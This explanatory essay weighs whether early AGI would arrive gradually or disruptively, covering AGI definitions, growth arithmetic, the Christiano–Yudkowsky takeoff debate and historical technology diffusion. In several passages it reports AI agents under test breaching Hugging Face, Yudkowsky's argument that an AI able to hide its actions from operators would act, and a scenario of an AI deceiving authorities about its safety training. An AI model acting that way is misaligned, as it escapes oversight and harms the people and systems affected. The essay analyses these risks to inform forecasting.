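# Would early AGI be visibly disruptive or gradual? Capability growth, economic change and tail risk in AI forecasting

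## What is being predicted, and how it could be seen

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Forecasters have long disagreed about how the first AGI would affect the world. Some expect economic growth to speed up noticeably before AGI arrives. Others expect it to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, and still others expect years of apparent calm and then a sudden change. Governments, firms and the public would have a different amount of warning in each case.

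In September 2026 prominent people began to say that AGI had already arrived. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*). Four days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived" (post linked in Information Age, 2026, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*). Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought such declarations premature, according to a Financial Times report of 16 September relayed by CNA. He stands by his forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028.

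Brockman's fuller view is more cautious than his slogan. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he recalled that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and said that "it hasn't played out like that at all". He guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI, which is hard to reconcile with a single date of arrival.

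Huang's post carries less weight. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out that it was his second such declaration of the year. The first time, he had in mind the modest feat of an AI agent creating a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* records that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. He also has a commercial interest, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more to come, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. He may still be right, but nobody can check his claim or Brockman's. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, a research society with its own conference and journal, found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold.

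### Three definitions and one system

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into two conditions. The system must be good at many kinds of work, and it must do that work without a person directing every step. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. This matters for forecasting because the threshold can change. When software makes a task cheap, that task's share of the total value of work shrinks, and "economically valuable work" increasingly means whatever people still earn money by doing. Abilities that would have met the definition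 in 2018 might therefore not meet it a decade later.

According to CNA's summary, Google DeepMind defines AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, without reference to wages or markets. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at the company had earlier proposed a graded scale in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, describes the scale's five levels, which run from "Emerging" (matching unskilled people at non-physical tasks) to "Superhuman" (outperforming every skilled person).

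A third kind of definition depends only on the machine's effects. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, has tied true AGI to world economic growth of 10% a year. METR lists this beside a threshold of $100 billion in profits, which reportedly came from the 2023 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, the two companies amended their deal in April 2026 so that OpenAI's payments no longer depend on technological progress. Brockman has since called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

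The chatbots of 2023 fare differently under the three definitions. DeepMind's scale classed ChatGPT and Gemini as "Emerging AGI", its lowest level. They failed the charter's test, since they performed below the median skilled person in most domains, and they came nowhere near lifting world growth to 10%. Some researchers still called them AGI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes a 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that language models had become general once they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. On this view, generality and skill are separate dimensions, so the first language models could be general while barely articulate, just as a pocket calculator can be superhuman while narrow.

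Astra is much stronger, but whether it counts as AGI still depends on the definition. It clearly ranks higher on DeepMind's scale. Whether it meets the definition in OpenAI's charter is unclear, partly because OpenAI left out the most relevant evidence. Tech Trenches found no result for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, in either the launch announcement or the accompanying safety document. Even a high score would have settled little, since GDPval consists of one-off tasks and most jobs run for months. No model could pass Nadella's test on the day of its release, because growth takes at least a year of use to show.

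The economic tests can also misidentify AGI. A narrow product could earn $100 billion, while a highly capable general system might earn little and add little to growth if its makers gave it away or regulators kept it out of hospitals and courts.

So the choice of definition can decide whether AGI will be visible. Nadella's definition guarantees that it will be visible in output, because nothing counts as AGI until output shows it. By the lowest level of DeepMind's scale, AGI arrived around 2023, and growth continued much as before. The disagreement is worth having only for definitions between these two, such as the charter's or the one METR adopts for its own use, which is AI that can do nearly all desk work as well as an expert, including difficult projects that take months.

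### Four things that can be visible

People who say that AGI will or will not be obvious may be referring to any of four quantities, which can change at very different speeds.

Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it up well and tests it. It is visible in test results, so few people outside the field see it. The set-up can change those results a good deal. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on one puzzle benchmark, depending on whether the testers let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next.

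Diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use. Surveys of firms and records of usage can track it, but a count of users doesn't show how much they get from the technology. Brockman told Stratechery that ChatGPT has about a billion users and that perhaps a third of Americans use it every week. He also conceded that people who treat it as a replacement for a search engine may not benefit from smarter models. AI is therefore already widely used, though perhaps not in much depth. The difficulty of connecting AI systems to other software also slows diffusion. For two years they could work with most software only through purpose-built connections, and Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that Brockman called this a bottleneck. Brockman hopes that a model able to operate a screen, keyboard and mouse will get around the problem. If he is right, diffusion could speed up even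 if capability improves no faster than before.

Measured output is what national statisticians record, chiefly gross domestic product (GDP) and output per hour worked. A change is visible in these series when it moves them by more than their usual fluctuation. Two things limit how much AI moves them. First, statisticians value most things at the price paid, so free services barely register. Brockman says that 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, but where they pay nothing, the answers add almost nothing to GDP, however useful they are. Second, an industry's effect on total output depends on its size. If AI doubled the output of an industry that makes up 1% of the economy, total output would rise once by 1%, or 0.2 percentage points a year if spread over five years. Ben Goertzel, an early champion of AGI research, told Musser that Astra does nothing he could not do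 himself, but does it faster. The hours he saves will add to GDP only if he or somebody else uses them to produce something that people buy.

Public awareness is what people believe is happening. It shows in opinion polls, politics and prices, including long-term interest rates, which should rise if investors come to expect very fast growth. It follows capability loosely at best. In April 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, expected AGI within three to five years. By August, Fortune (2025) was reporting that enthusiasm had cooled. Schmidt was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "not a super-useful term". In the first half of 2026 the investor Marc Andreessen said on a podcast that AI had crossed the AGI threshold some three months before and that the public vastly underestimated its progress, as TechRadar's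 *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'* reports. The models improved throughout these eighteen months or so, while the mood among well-informed people fell and then recovered.

### The arithmetic of growth

Arguments about output turn on growth rates, and the rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. An economy that grows at a rate g each year is (1 + g)^t times its original size after t years. Set that equal to 2 and solve for t:

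doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is a fraction, so that 2% is 0.02.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 4.7% | 15.1 years | 1.6 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 4.0 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate estimates the doubling time well at the top of the table but poorly at the bottom, where it gives 0.7 years for growth of 100%.

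Rich countries are used to growth of roughly 2%. A rise to 4.7% would more than halve the doubling time and transform living standards over a working life, but it would be easy to miss at first. After one year the economy would be only 2.6% larger than it would otherwise have been, a gap that an ordinary recession or recovery could hide. After five years the gap would be 14%, which would be hard to explain away. Growth of 30%, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, would be obvious without statistical analysis. Much of the disagreement over whether AGI would be visible in output is therefore about which of the growth rates in the table it would produce, and for how long.

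### The predictions, and what they leave open

With these quantities separated, it is possible to state the rival forecasts so that evidence could count against them. There are four:

- AI that falls short of AGI will raise growth visibly before AGI arrives, as in the AI researcher Paul Christiano's test, which asks whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.
- Firms and households will absorb AGI gradually, and growth will stay in or near its ordinary range.
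- Output and daily life will change little until AI passes some threshold, and then change will come too fast for institutions to adjust as it happens.
- Disruption will show up in events, such as the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI models under test, before it shows up in output.

Calm statistics are of limited use in telling these forecasts apart. Gradual absorption predicts calm, as does the forecast of a sudden break until the break comes, and the events-first forecast allows for it. Calm would count against only the forecast of early acceleration, and only once AGI has arrived. If Huang is right about when that happens, any acceleration due before AGI should already be in the figures, but if Legg is right, it may still have years to appear.

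Even with better data, a correct forecast of the typical path would not settle how much attention the unusual paths deserve. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to ten more years of 2% growth and a 10% chance to ten years of 15% growth. Her median forecast is an economy 22% larger, which sounds like business as usual, but her mean forecast is an economy 50% larger, and about three-fifths of that expected gain comes from the case she thinks unlikely.

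If two percentage points of probability move from the calm case to a catastrophe that leaves output at half its present level, the median does not change and the average falls only from 1.50 to 1.49 times present output. Most governments would pay a great deal to avoid a one-in-fifty chance of losing half the economy, but neither figure makes that risk visible.

A decade without a sudden break would be only weak evidence that none will ever come. If the chance of a break were 2% a year, there would still be an 82% chance of ten years passing without one. Someone who began by giving this hypothesis a probability of 50%, and the hypothesis that no break ever comes the other 50%, should still give the first 45% after those ten years.

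## Whether weaker AI would change the world before AGI does

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) is the main source of the forecast that growth will visibly speed up before AGI arrives. Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody usually builds the worse version first. An AI system slightly worse than an extremely capable one would still be enormously useful, and its owners would use it wherever that was profitable. He thought it would raise growth almost as much as its successor and give an army almost as large an advantage. The same reasoning applies to each earlier system, so a series of increasingly disruptive systems would come first. Extremely powerful AI would therefore arrive "in a world where crazy stuff is already happening".

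Few people dispute that worse versions usually come first. The argument depends on Christiano's claim that a system with nearly the same abilities will have nearly the same impact.

### The four-year test

Christiano turned the argument into a prediction that could eventually be tested against economic statistics. He predicted a slow takeoff, meaning that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected output to double over eight years before it doubles over two.

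"Slow" is a misleading name for this. At growth of 3% a year, world output takes 23 years to double. Doubling it in four takes average growth of 19% a year, which the world as a whole has never come near. Christiano called it slow only by comparison with the alternative, in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between. The blog Astral Codex Ten compared gradual progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still very steep. Its example was a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would need only about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them.

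Christiano held his view with moderate confidence. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He also wrote in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that he did not feel he really understood the opposing view.

### Yudkowsky's reply

The main proponent of the opposing view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who went through the essay passage by passage in a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). In his main scenario, world output grows by about 5% a year until a system crosses some threshold and kills everyone within seconds. Growth never reaches 30%, let alone 3,000%, because everyone dies first. He also objected to the claim that a slow takeoff means bigger effects sooner. That may be true counting back from the arrival of superintelligence (AI far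 beyond human ability), but people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects later than he does, counting forward from today.

Yudkowsky accepted that weaker AI would exist before AGI but denied that it would matter much. He argued that the Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but these were not aircraft that flew at a fifth of its speed. Similarly, no company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas a year early and ended up with a tenth of Amazon's market value. Christiano has replied that start-ups which make sudden, unpredictable technical leaps are rare and account for a small share of all technological progress. The Amazon example is also weak because gradual progress in a technology can be hard to see when one company wins the market, and online shopping as a whole grew through many firms. Yudkowsky partly conceded this when he allowed that whole industries sometimes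 make money on the way to their greatest product.

Yudkowsky's nuclear example is better. In a reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor determines whether their number grows or shrinks. After 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 leaves about 0.005% of the original number, while a factor of 1.001 gives about 22,000 times the original number. Christiano had said only that an AI mediocre at improving itself would come before one that was great at it. Yudkowsky expected AI that improves AI to behave like the reactor, so that the gap between the two would be perhaps a month, or perhaps an hour.

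The reactor also shows how there might be some warning. Below the threshold, each neutron supplied from outside leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, where k is the multiplication factor. That total is two when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. If AI research worked like this, human researchers would see their work multiplied well before the process could run without them. How long that period lasted would depend on how quickly k rose, which neither man could derive from first principles.

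Christiano and Yudkowsky also drew opposite lessons from human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have had almost none of our effect on the planet, so a small change in design seems to have produced a huge jump in impact. Christiano answered that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make their systems useful and so will add general intelligence as soon as a crude form of it helps. Yudkowsky thought this explained the evidence away. He argued that a small evolutionary change opened up a vast range of abilities, so such changes exist and AI developers could come across one too. He is right that the human case proves a jump is possible, but one case can't show how likely it is.

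He did concede that the training method behind modern AI leads somewhat more towards systems with broad but shallow abilities. A billion people use chatbots, years before most experts would call any system AGI. This fits his concession and supports Christiano's claim that weaker systems come first and find buyers, but it does not yet support Christiano's claim about growth.

### Secrecy, money and permission

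Secrecy could keep even a very capable AI from having any effect until late. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would do nothing forbidden, because it would expect to be caught, while one able to hide everything would act. A small gain in ability could then take an AI from having no effect to having a total one. He also expected research prototypes to be well ahead of anything on sale. Christiano has since said that he predicts fairly continuous improvement in performance, but that risk need not emerge gradually. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted even though people could find out what they had done, and people did find out. This is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, though a system that better understood the consequences of being caught might have waited.

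Christiano argues from investment that if a company can raise $X to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could almost certainly have raised half as much to train a system that would merely transform the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Investors would not pass up such profits, so the weaker system should get built. Yudkowsky thought this assumed the smooth progress it was supposed to prove, since half the money may buy a system that falls below a critical capability threshold. He was willing to imagine a company making a fortune by selling superhuman translation for six months, but that would not double world output. Even if Christiano's argument succeeds completely, it gives only six months' warning, and his test requires four years.

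They disagreed most concretely about deployment. Christiano expected the delay between invention and use to shrink as systems improved, so moderately powerful AI would take a moderate amount of time to spread. Yudkowsky thought most of the delay had little to do with technology. He pointed out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and that the remaining months are spent on bureaucracy. He argued that governments could double output by opening their borders and letting people build houses. Since they forbid both, he expected them to forbid AI from building houses too.

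If law and custom held half the world economy to growth of 2% a year, the other half would have to grow by about 31% a year, nearly tripling, for total output to double in four years. It would be very hard for software, advertising and other unregulated industries to grow that fast. But rules differ between countries, and a government that saw a neighbour growing at 15% would have a strong reason to relax its own. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore persuasive about the first few years of a technology but less so about a decade. Christiano's forecast needs enough time between useful AI and overwhelming AI, and the two men disagreed from the start about whether there would be enough.

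### Why a steady rise might still look sudden

Even if nothing holds deployment back, output could stay calm for years while AI grows very fast. Suppose AI produces 0.1% of the world's output and doubles its production every year, while everything else grows at 2%. If the two simply add together, growth in any year is

growth = 2% + 98% × (AI's share of output at the start of the year)

because the AI part grows by 100% and the rest by 2%. Growth therefore passes 5% once AI's share is above 3.1%, passes 10% once it is above 8.2%, and passes 50% once it is above 49%.

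| Year | AI's share at start of year, simple addition | Growth, simple addition | Growth if AI and people complement each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 11.0% |
| 6 | 2.8% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| 7 | 5.4% | 7.3% | 18.3% |
| 8 | 10.0% | 11.8% | 23.5% |
| 10 | 30.0% | 31.4% | 36.9% |
| 11 | 45.7% | 46.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 | 62.2% | 63.0% | 53.1% |

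With simple addition, growth first passes 5% in year 7, 10% in year 8 and 50% in year 12, even though the AI doubles every year throughout. A statistician would see very little for five years, then see growth rise from 4.8% to nearly 47% in another five.

This still counts as a slow takeoff. World output completes its first four-year doubling early in year 11, and it never doubles in one year because its annual growth can approach 100% but not reach it. If AI's production quadrupled every year instead, world output would grow by 6.5% in year 3, 19% in year 4, 59% in year 5 and 145% in year 6. The first one-year doubling would begin about halfway through year 5, when output was only 1.6 times its level four years earlier, so takeoff would be fast. Takeoff changes from slow to fast when AI's production grows slightly more than threefold each year.

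Christiano has used a version of this calculation. When he estimated AI revenue in the billions of dollars, he judged that AI's production was more than tripling each year, and raised his probability of a fast takeoff from about 30% to between 40% and 50%. Nearly all of that probability was for worlds close to the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff. He gave less than 10% to the kind of leap that Yudkowsky's side describes. He thought the answer would depend mostly on how much revenue AI earned before it became transformative. In his view, tens of trillions of dollars would make a slow takeoff very likely, while tens or hundreds of billions would leave it in doubt.

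Simple addition assumes that AI and people do the same work separately. In practice they often complement each other, as when a program drafts a contract and a lawyer negotiates it, and together they produce more than the sum of what each could produce alone. The last column of the table shows a mild case. If A is what AI could produce alone and H what people could, total output is

A + H + 2√(A × H)

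with A and H starting and growing exactly as before. Growth now passes 5% in year 2 and 10% in year 5, but still does not pass 50% until year 12. (Economists would say that the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input replaces the other, is 2.) The early years look so lively partly because this AI is already worth more than its 0.1% suggests: switching it off would cost the economy about 6% of output. A smaller starting value would push all the dates back. It would not change the time between them, however, and growth takes about ten years to climb from 5% to 50%, against five with simple addition.

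Complementarity can change the result of Christiano's test from fast to slow takeoff. If AI's production quadruples every year, output in this version grows 2.8-fold over the four years before its first one-year doubling begins. Christiano thought something like this might happen because AI systems have been better at short tasks than at long ones, which leaves people to plan and supervise the long ones. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would make takeoff unambiguously slow. Critics replied that full automation would have such large advantages that firms would soon stop combining AI with human labor. Economists' models of bottlenecks show that where some human task is indispensable, complementarity eventually holds growth down as well as spreading it out.

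### Kokotajlo's case against watching GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks economic output is the wrong thing to watch. People who worry about AI want to know when they will lose the ability to change the outcome, which he calls the point of no return. AI progress could cause both that loss and faster economic growth, but they might depend on different AI abilities, which would take different amounts of time to have an effect, so anyone who expects both to happen at the same time has to explain why.

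He offers several ways in which control could be lost before growth speeds up. Raising growth across the world means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, which takes years. Seizing power can be faster, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run costs as much as 7,300 workers on $50,000 a year, so it will not replace many of them, but a political faction might find it cheap. Rival powers might also keep their best systems off the market. And an AI that opposed human interests might only need to persuade the authorities that its safety training had worked, when many respected people were already saying so.

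Kokotajlo also used European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, although world output had barely departed from its ancient trend. Christiano objected that growth in the conquering countries was already unusual by then. Britain's population, for example, grew by about 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.18% for the world. Kokotajlo agreed that this weakened his precedent. Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because AI products take much less time to develop than earlier technologies and firms could profit from one generation before a much better one replaced it.

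Kokotajlo claimed only that loss of control might well come first, but that is enough to make normal GDP figures poor reassurance. His definition of a slow takeoff depends on conditions before the point of no return, such as whether there are warning incidents, whether the people in charge understand the danger, and whether power is spread among many actors. These conditions are closer to what matters than GDP is, but observers could easily disagree about whether they hold. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests a measure between the two. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI could do all the intellectual work in them. She suspects that many people who expect AGI soon but feel little alarm are assuming that this number will stay small.

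### What Christiano says now

Christiano has become much more worried. He runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, though he speaks only for himself. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the same period nearer to 10% than to 1%. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), he called the risk of a takeover within three years high, and said that building AI in the fastest and easiest way would make a takeover something like a coin flip. He added that these numbers are subjective opinion and are not based on a quantitative model or a comparable set of past events.

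In interview extracts quoted by the blogger thezvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano admits that AI has moved "way faster than I anticipated". Two recent developments changed his mind further. AI systems became much better at research in mathematics and computer science, and data from Anthropic and METR were consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled over the previous six to twelve months.

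He still expects lesser versions to come before greater ones, and now applies this idea to disasters. He says the Hugging Face breach followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim to seize control permanently. But the order of events he expects has changed, perhaps more than he acknowledges. In 2018 he expected the economy to be transformed first. The danger he describes now would come from AI that automates AI research inside the laboratories, a feedback loop that could run with few outside customers. If it led to a takeover within a year, the economy would hardly have begun to accelerate, which is the sequence Kokotajlo warned about. Kokotajlo now gives a probability of more than 50% to an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, according to *AI researchers debate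 what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil, who debated him there and does not expect full automation until about 2040, still gives it 20%.

The economist Robin Hanson draws a different conclusion from the same results. In Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, he argues that AI has improved mostly at mathematics and coding, and that a country which trained its people mainly in mathematics would not get rich by selling mathematical advice. He sees little sign that AI is getting much better at most other jobs. This is a good objection to a forecast of early growth, but a weaker one to Christiano's present worry, which requires AI to become good at one more subject, machine learning. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano expects this because machine learning resembles mathematics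 and, although it is messier and needs more computing power, attracts far more money and attention.

On such short timetables his four-year test becomes very hard to pass. Suppose world output grew by 3% in each year from 2024 to 2026. If the first one-year doubling began in January 2028, takeoff would count as slow only if output had grown by 83% in 2027. If it began in January 2029, growth would have to average 37% a year in 2027 and 2028. But superintelligence might not double output straight away, because even superhuman engineers would need time to build factories and power stations. If output grew by 5%, 15%, 30% and 50% in successive years and then doubled in the fifth, the takeoff would count as slow, even if the AI behind it had gone from ordinary to superhuman in a few months.

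## What past technologies suggest about speed

Much of the disagreement over takeoff is about how long people take to put a new technology to use. Economic historians have studied that delay for steam, electricity and computers, and it usually lasted decades. Forecasters who expect AGI's effects to look like ordinary economic growth rely heavily on these precedents.

### The dynamo and the computer

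Thomas Edison patented his light bulb in 1880. Twenty years later, only 3% of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!). Productivity in US manufacturing did not surge until after the First World War, as David and Wright found in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

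Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, traced the delay to the layout of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned overhead shafts, with the machines crowded around them. The first owners to electrify mostly replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts, which brought almost no measurable gain, according to Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. The gain came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Factories no longer needed shafts, so they could be light, single-storey buildings with the machines arranged in the order that materials moved through them. But few owners were willing to demolish a working mill to build a factory like this.

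Steam had been slow too. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that its gains came only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. Steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to raise overall growth much, and a small AI sector could likewise double every year without much effect.

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, replied that the same thing had happened with electricity. Some economists objected that the two technologies had little in common, and he answered them in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*. Later growth supported his argument. US output per hour grew noticeably faster for about a decade from the mid-1990s, and economists usually attribute much of that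 to computers.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have shown how a new technology can make productivity appear to fall at first and later appear to grow faster than it really does, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt the technology spend heavily on retraining staff and redesigning their processes, and national statistics miss most of this investment. For example, a firm whose 100 workers produce $10 million of goods a year might assign ten of them to redesign the business. Output would fall to $9 million and measured productivity would fall by 10%, although the ten would have made something of lasting value. If all 100 returned to production the next year and the new methods let them make $12 million of goods, measured productivity would rise by 33%. But if the redesign was worth the $1 million of goods that the firm gave up, the true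 rise would be only 20%, from $10 million to $12 million.

Productivity can fall while firms reorganise around a useful technology, as the J-curve describes, but it also falls when a firm wastes a year on a useless reorganisation. We therefore can't tell from weak productivity figures alone whether a technology has failed or will succeed. Faster growth at the firms that reorganised first would be better evidence.

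### A forecast of decades

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades, even if its abilities keep improving fast. They divide the process into four stages, each with its own speed. The examples below come from slides that Narayanan prepared for the World Bank.

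| Stage | What has to happen | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers extend what models can do | Large language models | Some lessons come only from real use |
| Applications | Developers turn models into products | AI code editors | Able models are often unreliable |
| Adoption | People learn to use the products | Individuals creating simple apps | Habits change slowly |
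| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and norms change | Extreme personalisation | Many people have to agree |

The AI program AlphaZero surpassed every human at chess after about three hours of play against itself. Self-driving cars have taken about twenty years to develop, because each improvement needs trials on real roads. Trials in real conditions also proved necessary for a hospital tool that predicts sepsis. It looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases on the wards.

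Since the forecast depends on the later stages, the quality of a new model neither supports nor refutes it. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, when the lukewarm reception of GPT-5 in 2025 won them new readers. This makes the forecast hard to test. They expect 2027 to look much like 2025 but decline to describe 2035 or 2045, because they think people's choices will decide how those years turn out.

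Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their conclusion in 2026, but their argument for it has shifted. Their original essay judged AI's effect on real software engineering to be modest, as far as anyone could measure it. By June, in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) were calling its adoption by programmers exceptionally rapid. They now divide much office work into three layers, which are deciding, executing and delivering. They argue that AI compresses the middle layer, but people still have to choose what to build, check the result, answer for it and understand the business well enough to do so. In a July interview quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan went further and said that AI would do any task that somebody can specify precisely, leaving people the work that nobody can specify in advance.

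So in software, at least, the forecast now depends on humans keeping the outer layers, deciding and verifying, rather than on slow adoption. Those layers may not be so cleanly separate from execution. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that his own understanding remains the key to his value, but he finds that AI already helps him decide and verify too (Willison (2026)). If executing takes half of an engineer's time, eliminating it can at most double her output, but if AI also halves the time she spends on everything else, her output can quadruple.

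### How fast people have taken up AI

By one measure, generative AI has spread much faster than the personal computer. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes figures that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss: 40% of US adults were using generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while the PC took three years to reach 20%. But PCs were expensive, whereas anyone with a browser could try a chatbot.

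Most people also used AI very little. In August 2024 it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of US working hours, which would be enough to raise labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. These figures imply that people produced about a quarter more per hour with AI than without it. If 40% of workers used AI, they averaged between half an hour and three and a half hours of use in a 40-hour week. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI may even have spread more slowly than the PC, after accounting for hours of use.

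The internet spread gradually, which gave people time to learn. Many first tried it at work or at a friend's house and bought a computer years later, when prices had fallen and there were more websites to visit. AI developers can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people on the day they finish it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, though it feels much faster because everyone has to decide at once whether to use each new ability.

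They point out that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on any given day almost a year after their release. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are good reasons to distrust headline user counts, but they describe AI before coding agents became dependable. They also argued that ChatGPT's growth had slowed sharply, because it reached 100 million users in two months but had only 200 million a year later. That example is already out of date, since Brockman now puts the number at about a billion.

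### Would AGI blend into 2% growth?

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, told Patel in October 2025 that he had looked for the effects of computers and mobile phones in GDP figures and could not find them (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). The first iPhone had no App Store, and its effects were spread over so many years that they caused no visible change in GDP growth. He expected AI to spread just as gradually and to help keep growth at about 2%.

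The history of electricity does not fully support Karpathy's claim. David found that electricity did produce a surge in productivity, though it came late. The claim is better supported over the long run, since neither electricity nor computers permanently raised growth in rich countries.

Patel replied that AGI would be different because it is "labor itself". He argued that talented immigrants find jobs or start companies without waiting for somebody to work out how to fit them into the economy, and that billions of AI workers might do the same. He added that places with many capable people and little capital, such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen, have grown by 10% or more a year for decades. Karpathy answered that computers were labour too, since they took over information processing that people used to do, and growth continued as before. He thought Patel was imagining a complete and fully flexible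 mind, whereas real systems would do some things well and fail at others.

But AGI roughly means a fully flexible mind, and *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* fairly objects that Karpathy is partly denying that premise. When computers replaced clerks, the clerks could move to work that computers could not do. Karpathy himself defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, so no such work would be left. His forecast is more convincing for the years before such a system exists. Patel's examples also have a weakness, because Hong Kong and Shenzhen grew fast partly by adopting technology that richer places had already invented.

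Karpathy has since changed his mind about the pace of AI, at least in programming. In October 2025 he said that agents "just don't work" and would need about a decade of improvement. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced in February, he wrote that coding agents basically hadn't worked before December and basically had since, and that this change had happened "not gradually". The post did not withdraw his forecast of 2% growth, but it weakens his case for it, because he had told Patel that there would be no sudden jump in what AI could do.

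### The Industrial Revolution and earlier jumps

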